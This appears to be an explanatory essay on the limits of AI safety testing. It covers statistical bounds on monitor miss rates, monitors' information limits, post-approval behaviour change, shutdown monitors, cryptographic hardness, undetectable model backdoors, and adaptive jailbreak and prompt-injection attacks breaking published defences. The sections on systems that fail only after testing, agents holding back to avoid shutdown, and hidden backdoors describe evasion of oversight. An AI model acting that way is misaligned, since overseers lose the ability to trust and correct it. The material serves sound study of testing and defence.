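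A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate both depend on which cases the tester counts. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had language models write programs for arcade games and other tasks, then changed the environment so that some of the programs failed. In the game Seaquest, a monitor that looked for anything unusual in a program's records missed 5% of the failures. It raised false alarms on at most 3% of runs in the original game, but on 69% of the cases where the game had changed and the program still worked. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the program's success count fell below half its usual level, missed 7% of failures and raised false alarms in 11% of those harmless cases.

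### A clean run of 300 trials

Suppose a tester shows a monitor 300 harmful cases and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, n independent trials without a miss give an upper limit of about 3/n, because a miss rate of 3/n would produce no misses only about 5% of the time. The same calculation applies to the failure rate of a system under test.

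| Trials, all clean | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A single miss in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This bound doesn't require a theory of how the system works, and drug regulators rely on it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect never appears in a drug's trials, companies use the 3/n rule to set an upper limit on its risk.

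AI developers have reported clean results from much smaller tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) collects examples from developers' safety documents. In one example from 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini failed all 10 attempts at a task. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on that task, and they give no limit for other tasks.

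The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low in at most 5% of tests. It isn't the probability that this particular monitor is good. That probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift those beliefs. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 harmless responses multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they multiply the odds by only 1.3. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts would pass it 81% of the time.

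Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence without a larger number of prompts. Suppose a team would find a flaw in 90% of unsafe models and wrongly report one in 10% of safe models. If they find nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to match this when the choice is between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. It is difficult to find out whether the testers are that good, which requires trying them on models already known to be unsafe.

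The 3/n rule also assumes trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has 10 prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, then 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial when each prompt is based on the last response.

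A more serious assumption is that the trials resemble the requests the system will get in use. A test can't put an upper bound on the rate of harm for a kind of request it never includes, however many clean results it produces. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since the benchmarks imitate malicious requests and most real queries are ordinary. But calculating a harm rate for real use from such a test requires a further argument connecting the two.

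### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers usually find a failure, fix it and test again rather than run one test of a fixed size, and this can make the stated confidence false. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials of a test. If the developer runs the whole test up to ten times and none of the fixes helps, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%.

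*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet found. The classic estimate of this chance comes from ecology, where researchers want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. If many of the species they have seen turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. Li and colleagues calculate a limit after every trial, and all the limits are correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer can therefore check the latest limit at any time and stop testing when it is low enough. On records of real coding agents' work, the new limits were tighter than those from the classic estimate, even though the classic limits were valid only for a test of fixed length.

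The method treats failures that testers have already seen as solved, so an agent that often deletes files could still get a low figure if testers had already seen it do so. It also gives a new way to misformat a document the same weight as a new way to leak a password, unless the developer excludes minor failures. The basic version requires test tasks drawn at random from those the system will face. An extension permits a different mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how that mix differs from real use.

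### The limit set by what a monitor can see

More testing gives a better estimate of a monitor's miss rate but doesn't lower it. The lowest possible miss rate depends on how different harmful and harmless cases look to the monitor. Let P₁ be the distribution of what it sees in harmful cases, and P₀ the distribution in harmless ones. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of views. Every monitor raises an alarm on some set of views, A. Its detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), so

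detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

This limit holds for any monitor, even one with unlimited intelligence and computing power. If harmful and harmless cases look identical, the total variation distance (TV) between them is zero, and the monitor can do no better than raising alarms at random. Differential privacy uses a similar limit to protect people from an attacker who studies a model, but here the limit restricts the defender.

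Suppose a monitor can detect only whether an agent used the internet, which happens in 30% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones. The total variation distance (TV) between these two distributions is 0.2. Flagging every session with internet use catches 30% of the harmful sessions with a 10% false-alarm rate, which is the most the inequality allows. If the developer can accept a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the best policy is to flag a random tenth of the sessions with internet use, which catches 3% of the harmful sessions. The inequality would allow 21%, so a monitor may do much worse than the bound at a particular false-alarm rate even if it uses all the information it has.

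*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes how Sadasivan and colleagues applied this inequality in 2023 to software that detects AI-written text. As language models write more like people, the distance shrinks and every detector gets worse.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures how close real monitors come to the limit. In the experiment, an assistant serves several customers and may show one of them another's personal details, such as a delivery address. The monitor sees one conversation and has to decide whether the assistant leaked something. If Xu picks two addresses at random and flips a coin to decide which belongs to the customer, a leaked address looks just like a correct one, so TV is zero. To increase TV, Xu sometimes replaced the leaked value with one of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. If every leak has the wrong type, TV is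 1 and perfect detection is possible.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and scored them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm, and it can be at most ½ + ½TV. When TV was 0, the models scored about 50%, the maximum possible. When TV was 1, they averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. In a follow-up test, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Current models may use more of the available information.

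Cao and colleagues found similar waste in the programs written by OpenAI's Codex. Codex's failure checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, though the general monitor caught 95% of them from the same records. In a new set of programs, Codex's checks missed 69% of failures under the usual instructions, but 6% when the researchers told it that it would be called back to repair the program only if a check failed. A high measured miss rate therefore doesn't show that the harm is undetectable.

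When a monitor sees the same thing in the cases it must tell apart, better instructions can't help, but showing it something else can. Xu told the models to imagine how the assistant would have responded if another customer's data had been different, and they still scored at chance. When Xu reran the request with that data changed and gave the models a rule for comparing the responses, they scored 90.0%.

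*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the limit for agents that work through many tasks in a row. If everything a monitor sees across the series has the same distribution in harmful and harmless cases, the monitor flags both at exactly the same rate. A separate record of something the monitor never saw, such as which requests the operator had already rejected, could make perfect detection possible, but a longer history of the same uninformative views could not.

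### Small risks over many steps

Developers often measure risk for a single step, but an agent may take thousands. If each step independently has a risk e of serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

A risk of 0.1% per step accumulates to about 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Wu and colleagues calculate that a defence that stops 95% of attacks on each task is more likely than not to fail within 14 tasks.

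The total risk depends heavily on whether failures at different steps are independent. If the same hidden flaw causes every failure, all the steps may fail together in one run out of a thousand, which makes the total risk 0.1%. If each run contains exactly one failure, equally likely to fall on any of the 1,000 steps, the risk per step is still 0.1% but the total is 100%. When a developer knows only the average risk per step, the safe assumption is that the total could be as high as N × e. The 63% is a valid upper limit if the risk at each step is at most 0.1% regardless of what happened in earlier steps.

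Real failures may not compound steadily. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, attacks on an agent with a standard set of defences succeeded in 2.9% of runs with 5 rounds of work and 6.2% of runs with either 10 or 20. If the 5-round rate had compounded steadily, it would have reached about 11% at 20 rounds.

Testing whole tasks is usually better than testing single steps. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a 1,000-step task fails less than 5% of the time. Testing single steps would take about 58,000 steps without a failure, and the developer would have to assume that steps are independent. Testing the whole task would take 59 runs without a failure, which is about 59,000 steps, but only the runs would have to be independent of one another.

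### What can happen after a test ends

These bounds all assume the system fails at the same rate after the test as during it. Singh asks how much harm is possible if it doesn't.

The test in Singh's analysis is sequential: the tester updates a score after every trial and can stop early. The score starts at 1, and the system passes if the score reaches 160. The tester chooses a reference failure rate that would be normal and a higher rate to rule out. One set of robot simulations used 22.5% and 88%. A trial without a failure has a probability of 77.5% at the reference rate and 12% at the higher rate, so it multiplies the score by 77.5/12, or about 6.46. A failure multiplies the score by 22.5/88, or about 0.256. Three trials without a failure are therefore enough to pass, because 6.46³ is about 269. Ruling out a failure rate of 88% is a very weak claim, and Singh doesn't propose it as a safety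 standard.

The test is still valid. If the system fails 88% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 6.46 + 0.88 × 0.256, which is 1. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 160 is at most 1 in 160. At higher failure rates the game is unfavourable, so the chance is smaller. The trials don't need to be independent, as long as the failure rate on each trial is at least 88% whatever happened on earlier trials.

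A system that starts failing often only after the test isn't covered, because its failure rate was low while the tester was watching. Singh compares this to the software that let some cars pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road. An outsider who can tamper with the system's inputs could also cause this by waiting until the tester has approved the system.

To find how much extra harm is possible, suppose that a normal system fails at rate p, and that the test approves normal systems with probability at least 1 − γ. Approval permits H further trials that nobody inspects. The changed system looks exactly like a normal one until it is approved, so it has the same chance of approval. After that it fails at rate v, which adds v − p expected failures per trial, or H(v − p) in total. If the test doesn't approve it, there are no further trials and no extra failures. The expected excess is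 therefore at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

With H = 40, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and γ = 0.05, this is 40 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 26 extra failures. A normal system would have about 9 failures in 40 trials.

The choice of test affects this formula only through γ, the share of normal systems that the test may reject. Lowering the excess to 13.5 would require rejecting half of the normal systems. Making the test longer, randomising it or delaying the decision makes no difference if normal systems are approved equally often. Inspecting the system's internals could reveal a planned change, though cryptography can hide some behaviour from every efficient test.

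A stricter test also quickly requires many more trials. For a robot task with a reference failure rate of 45%, Singh calculates that ruling out a rate of 46% would take about 22,942 trials on average, while the experiments allowed 40. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so ruling out 55% would take only about 230. A stricter test supports a much more useful claim about the system during testing, but it doesn't change the formula for the excess afterwards.

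The theorem describes a worst case, and most systems have no reason to change when a test ends. Singh's experiments show only that such a change is possible in practice. In simulations of robots working together, a trial counted as a failure if the planned movements brought the robots too close to each other. In the most effective run, an intervention that began after approval led to failures in 34 of 36 trials. On a different robot task, 14 of 31 trials failed, about the same as the reference rate of 18 in 40, so that intervention seems to have had little effect. The clearest evidence comes from an AI agent that did simulated banking tasks. After passing 48 tests, it broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with an intervention and in none of 191 without one.

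### Continued monitoring and its price

The excess depends on nobody watching after approval, so the natural remedy is to keep watching. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work well, because false alarms accumulate just as failures do. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that repeated independent tests with any fixed chance of a false alarm are certain to raise one eventually. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common method that repeatedly tests recent results raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method designed to limit false alarms over the whole stream raised them on 3%.

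Singh's proposed monitor is of the second kind. It divides an imaginary stake of 1 equally among H bets, each on a different failure rate r above the reference rate p₀. A failure multiplies a bet by r/p₀, and a clean trial multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀). If the total ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05, the operator shuts the system down permanently. As long as the true failure rate stays at or below p₀, no bet grows on average, so the chance of a mistaken shutdown is at most 5% over the whole period.

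If failures run well ahead of the reference rate, the bet closest to the actual rate grows quickly. It starts at 1/H and has to stay below 1/α to avoid a shutdown, which limits how far ahead the failures can get. For periods of at least 8 trials, Singh proves that the number of failures above the reference rate is at most

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

This holds for every sequence of failures, including one chosen by an adversary who can see the monitor's current total. The limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of H. The table compares the limit with the excess from the earlier formula, for a system whose normal failure rate equals the reference rate of 22.5%.

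| Trials after approval | Expected excess, no monitoring | Largest excess with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 26 | 13 |
| 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 641 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 6,413 | 257 |

Over ten trials the guarantee is worthless, and over 10,000 it is very strong.

Spreading the stake over many failure rates is important because a system that fails half the time may never trigger a monitor that bets only on 88%. That monitor's gains and losses compound, so when the true failure rate is below about 58%, the losses on clean trials outweigh the gains on failures and its total tends to shrink over a long run. Singh calculates that the worst adversary could cause about 35 extra failures in 100 trials against that monitor and about 14 against the one that spreads its bets.

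Singh also tested the monitor on the banking agent, against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule. Without monitoring, the agent did 24 tasks and broke a security rule 12.00 times on average. With monitoring, it averaged 3.81 violations, but the monitor shut down 45 of 48 runs, and the agent did only 12.21 tasks on average. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. So about 5.9 of the 8.2 avoided violations are due to the agent doing fewer tasks. The other 2.3 are due to a lower rate of violations per task, probably because the adversary held back to avoid a shutdown.

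A monitor that bet on a single rate allowed 4.71 violations but let the agent do 16.69 tasks. That is 0.28 violations per task, compared with 0.31 for the monitor that spread its bets, so in this experiment the advantage of spreading the bets came entirely from stopping sooner. Whether stopping sooner is better depends on how much the tasks are worth. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an intervention.

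The guarantee also depends on a well-chosen reference rate. If the operator sets it at 22.5% and the system normally fails 10% of the time, an adversary can add 12.5 failures per 100 trials for as long as the system runs, on top of the limit in the table. Setting the reference rate below the normal rate would remove this slack, but it would also remove the protection against mistaken shutdowns.

The monitor can count only detected failures, so a high miss rate leaves harm outside the bound. It also acts only after a failure occurs, so if one failure could transfer a company's savings or injure a worker, the operator needs a control that blocks the action.

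## Guarantees against attackers with limited computing power

The encryption that protects bank logins and private messages would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key. Cryptographers therefore aim for security only against attackers who can do a limited amount of computation. Society relies on this restricted guarantee more than on any other, partly because an attacker can't just decide to have a trillion times as much computing power. Some other restrictions are easier to escape. Someone who uploads a picture can change as many pixels as they like, and someone who has an embedding can replace a linear probe with a neural network in minutes.

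### Turning a break into a solution

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely using published keys. Its security proofs are usually reductions, which show that anyone who can break a scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem with little extra work. If that problem is too hard to solve, nobody can break the scheme.

An encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979 has an unusually simple reduction. The public key is a large number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. To read the message, an attacker has to find a square root modulo N, which is a number whose square leaves that remainder.

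We can use an attacker who can do this to factor N. We pick a random number r, square it, and give the attacker the remainder after dividing by N. This remainder almost always has four square roots, and the attacker can't tell which one we started with, so half the time we get back a root s that is neither r nor N − r. Then s − r shares exactly one prime factor with N, and a quick calculation finds it.

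For example, let N be 77 and r be 10. The square of 10 leaves a remainder of 23, whose square roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the attacker returns 45, the difference between 45 and r is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7. Finding a factor this way takes two attempts on average, so if factoring N takes 2¹²⁸ operations, breaking the scheme takes at least about 2¹²⁷.

The same argument shows that the guarantee depends heavily on the threat model. An attacker who can trick the key's owner into decrypting chosen numbers gets their square roots and can use them to factor N. Modern schemes have proofs that cover such attackers.

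A reduction doesn't prove that the underlying problem is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof that any public-key scheme is secure would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous unproved conjecture. So this guarantee depends on an unproved assumption, unlike the theorems behind linear erasure or differential privacy. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, doesn't have a reduction to a simpler problem, and people trust it because nobody has found a practical attack.

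### What 128 bits means

A scheme has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, where one operation is roughly the work of trying one key. The table shows how long 2ⁿ operations would take on a machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys per second, a generous estimate even for a very large supercomputer.

| Security level | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 18 seconds |
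| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10³³ | 160 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |

A billion of these machines would still need about 11,000 years to search all the keys at the 128-bit level.

The security level can be lower than the length of the key. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common type on the web, was designed to give about 128 bits of security, because the number of operations in the best published general attacks is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. The level can also fall when someone finds a better attack. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes an attack on the 128-bit version of AES that takes about 2¹²⁶ operations, which is about a quarter of the work of trying every key but still far more than anyone can perform.

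### Why people rely on an unproved assumption

The best evidence for these assumptions is that skilled people have publicly tried to refute them for decades. The US standards agency NIST has run a contest for almost ten years to choose post-quantum algorithms, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Dustin Moody, who leads that work, told Johnson that every round of evaluation had eliminated at least one algorithm because of new flaws (*NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*, 2026).

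Researchers now also use AI models for this scrutiny. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that one of the company's models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No production system used HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check a full break like this one by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. Small speedups are much harder to verify.

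Designers also leave a safety margin. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude also sped up an attack on a seven-round version. Attacks on weakened versions give designers warning before the full cipher is in danger.

The last support is a plan to replace algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out how NIST will retire them. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the plan has federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 and a final cutoff in 2035. NIST now intends to speed up this schedule.

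Pimpale (2026) argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions that AI-powered mathematics might break. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), is more hopeful. He says that AI has become good at this work at about the best possible time, because the world is already choosing new algorithms and could gain real confidence in those that survive. The exception he allows, which nobody has ruled out, is a world in which secure public-key encryption is impossible and only ciphers with a shared secret key work.

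### Attacks that the proof leaves out

A security proof accounts for what the attacker computes and which messages they see. A real device also takes time, uses power and emits radio waves, and all of these can reveal the key. Attacks that exploit them are called side-channel attacks, and the proof does not cover them.

For example, suppose a server compares each guess with a secret 16-byte code, one byte at a time, and rejects the guess at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can only submit guesses faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find each byte separately. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, plus some repeats to average out noise. Programmers can prevent this by making the check take the same time whatever the input.

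Such mistakes also occur in expert code. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2024) found that several implementations of Kyber, including its official reference code, contained divisions that took longer for some secret values than for others. They used these timing differences to recover secret keys on a small computer, within minutes for one version of the flaw and a few hours for another. Kyber is the basis of ML-KEM, now NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. The flaw did not affect the mathematics, and programmers could fix it by changing the code.

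Another gap in the model is that an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later with a better algorithm or a quantum computer. If a hospital sends a record that must stay secret for thirty years, the assumption that attackers can't break the encryption must hold for all thirty. Replacing the algorithm next year doesn't protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

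### How SIKE failed

SIKE was a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on keys, attractive because its keys were very short. It was still a candidate in NIST's contest at the end of July 2022, when *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover its secret keys. The smallest version was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, but the attack broke it in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor, which is roughly 2⁴³ elementary steps.

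A secret key in SIKE is a map between two elliptic curves. To let both sides compute the same shared key, SIKE also publishes where the map sends certain points. Researchers had assumed that this extra information didn't help an attacker much, but Castryck and Decru combined it with a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the map. Their attack doesn't solve the more general problem of finding such a map without the extra points.

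The guarantee failed against an attacker inside the class, who used far less computing power than the claim allowed. The assumption that the underlying problem was hard was false, and nobody had noticed in eleven years. The code and the reasoning that linked the scheme to the problem were not at fault. A security level is therefore less certain than the calculation behind it suggests, especially for newer schemes whose hard problems have been studied less than factoring.

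The break did little practical harm. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some web connections in 2019, but combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. This combination, called a hybrid, protects against a wrong assumption and adds little overhead.

### Hardness results in 2026

Several assumptions about hard problems turned out to be false in 2026, though the effect on encryption has so far been small. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The time needed to solve it had grown roughly as n², and the new algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The other concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs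 of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

These gains are tiny at any realistic size. For a billion numbers, n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is only 1.6% less than n², before counting any overhead in the new algorithm. n would have to be about 2¹²⁵⁰ for the saving to reach half. Deployed encryption also doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

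The result matters more as a warning about reductions, which researchers had used to link dozens of problems to these two and argue that all of them were hard. When one algorithm succeeded, the same reductions produced faster algorithms for many of the others. Cryptographic schemes that rest on related assumptions could fail together in the same way, which is why NIST has tried to standardise algorithms based on different problems.

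Two other papers in October refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible and can support many of the same conclusions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that subexponential algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

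Anthropic's results on lattices in November came closer to deployed systems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems. As the structured part gets larger, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than experts had believed, but ML-KEM keeps that part at a fixed, small size. The group estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-KEM's weakest version, so older attacks still require much less computation. CIRG expects improvements to the attack and recommends hybrids, the highest security level each application can support, and systems that allow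 a quick change of algorithm.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Another discovery may be more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

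The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) noted a day later, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, that neither the companies nor the US government had explained whether the findings only weaken the affected algorithms or break them completely. Without knowing how much computation an attack takes, an outsider can't tell whether a 128-bit scheme now offers 120 bits of security or 40.

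Engineers have tried to guess what the discovery is. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from US government guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Google has announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use one such curve in March 2027. This fits the guess, but Google gave no reason. Some former government experts instead see these moves as preparation for an uncertain future. British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

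Secrecy gives defenders time to switch algorithms, but it also suspends the public scrutiny that made the old ones trustworthy. A 7 December update to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has already halted AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks such a halt is unwise and won't work. Goldwasser (2026) also argues, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is sound if other countries' labs are close behind. Switching soon seems right even if the weaknesses turn out to be modest, because attackers can store today's messages and decrypt them later.

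### When the defender has limited computing power

In machine learning, the defender's limited computing power can protect the attacker. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans. The firm could add a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that the bank may have no feasible way to detect the backdoor.

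If the bank can only run the model, the theorem applies to any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. No efficient test can then find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, except with negligible probability. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy on any test set the bank chooses without knowing the secret.

A stronger theorem covers a bank that can also inspect every weight and all the training data. For any efficient test D,

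|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

The proof is another reduction, in which anyone could use a test that detected the backdoor to solve a problem related to lattices. The theorem covers models trained with random Fourier features, a method that fixes a layer of random features and trains only the weights on top. It doesn't cover large language models as developers train them now, and it doesn't show that any existing model has a backdoor.

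The limits on monitors in the previous section come from missing information, so they apply even to a monitor with unlimited computing power. Here the backdoor leaves a difference in the weights, and a tester with unlimited computing power could find it. Better attacks on lattices could therefore weaken some encryption while making these backdoors easier to detect. But the theorem's assumption concerns lattices without extra structure, and CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built from such lattices.

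The bank has options besides detection. Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, including a backdoored one, so a certified radius still rules out every secret change smaller than the radius, though a backdoor that makes larger changes could still work. The bank could also supervise the training, but it would need to control the random numbers as well as the data and the program, because the firm can hide this kind of backdoor in its choice of random numbers alone.

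An embedding that holds a concept in encrypted form would pose the same problem. A hospital could test it with thousands of nonlinear probes and get the same results as if the concept were gone, while anyone with the key could read the concept perfectly. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce this kind of encryption, but a supplier of embeddings could add it on purpose.

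## How often stronger attackers have broken defences

Most defences for AI systems have no proof behind them. Their designers try existing attacks, find that few succeed, and publish the result. Four well-known studies since 2017 have retested such defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks broke 42 of 44 defences, at least in part. This is a good reason to distrust designers' own tests, but it doesn't show how often proven guarantees fail, because few if any of these defences had a proof.

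### Image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors designed to spot and reject altered images, which were all those proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. An attack succeeded if the altered image received the wrong label the attacker had chosen and also passed the detector. They then measured how much more the image had to be changed than when there was no detector.

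Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. Against an attacker who had full access to the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger.

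*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. It covered the defences said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except for two that came with proofs. The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set, such as a maximum change to any pixel. If these defences had come with guarantees against attackers within those limits, the successful attacks would have violated the guarantees.

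Seven of the nine defences made the gradient, which attackers use to choose their changes, useless or misleading. This stopped the designers' test attacks but did little to make the classifier robust. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy on attacked images to 9% or less, and broke the other partly, reducing its accuracy to 55%.

The two defences without this weakness classified 47% and 15% of attacked images correctly. The 47% belongs to adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, and is consistent with what its designers had claimed. But that classifier still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong, so a defence can survive one of these studies and still be far from secure.

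By 2020, more designers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that the designers of all thirteen had already used adaptive attacks. Designers may stop too early, since they have little reason to keep attacking a defence that seems to work.

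### Language models

Developers of language models worry about two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while doing a task for someone else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks, mostly scored in the same way as the designers' own, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

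Two of the defences change the prompt to emphasise the user's request or mark which text to trust. Against these, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

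Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but wasn't essential. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all of them, but this doesn't mean a typical participant could break every defence.

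The researchers set no tight limit on computing power and picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. This is a fair test of whether a defence can be relied on in the worst case, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary attackers, who may give up sooner.

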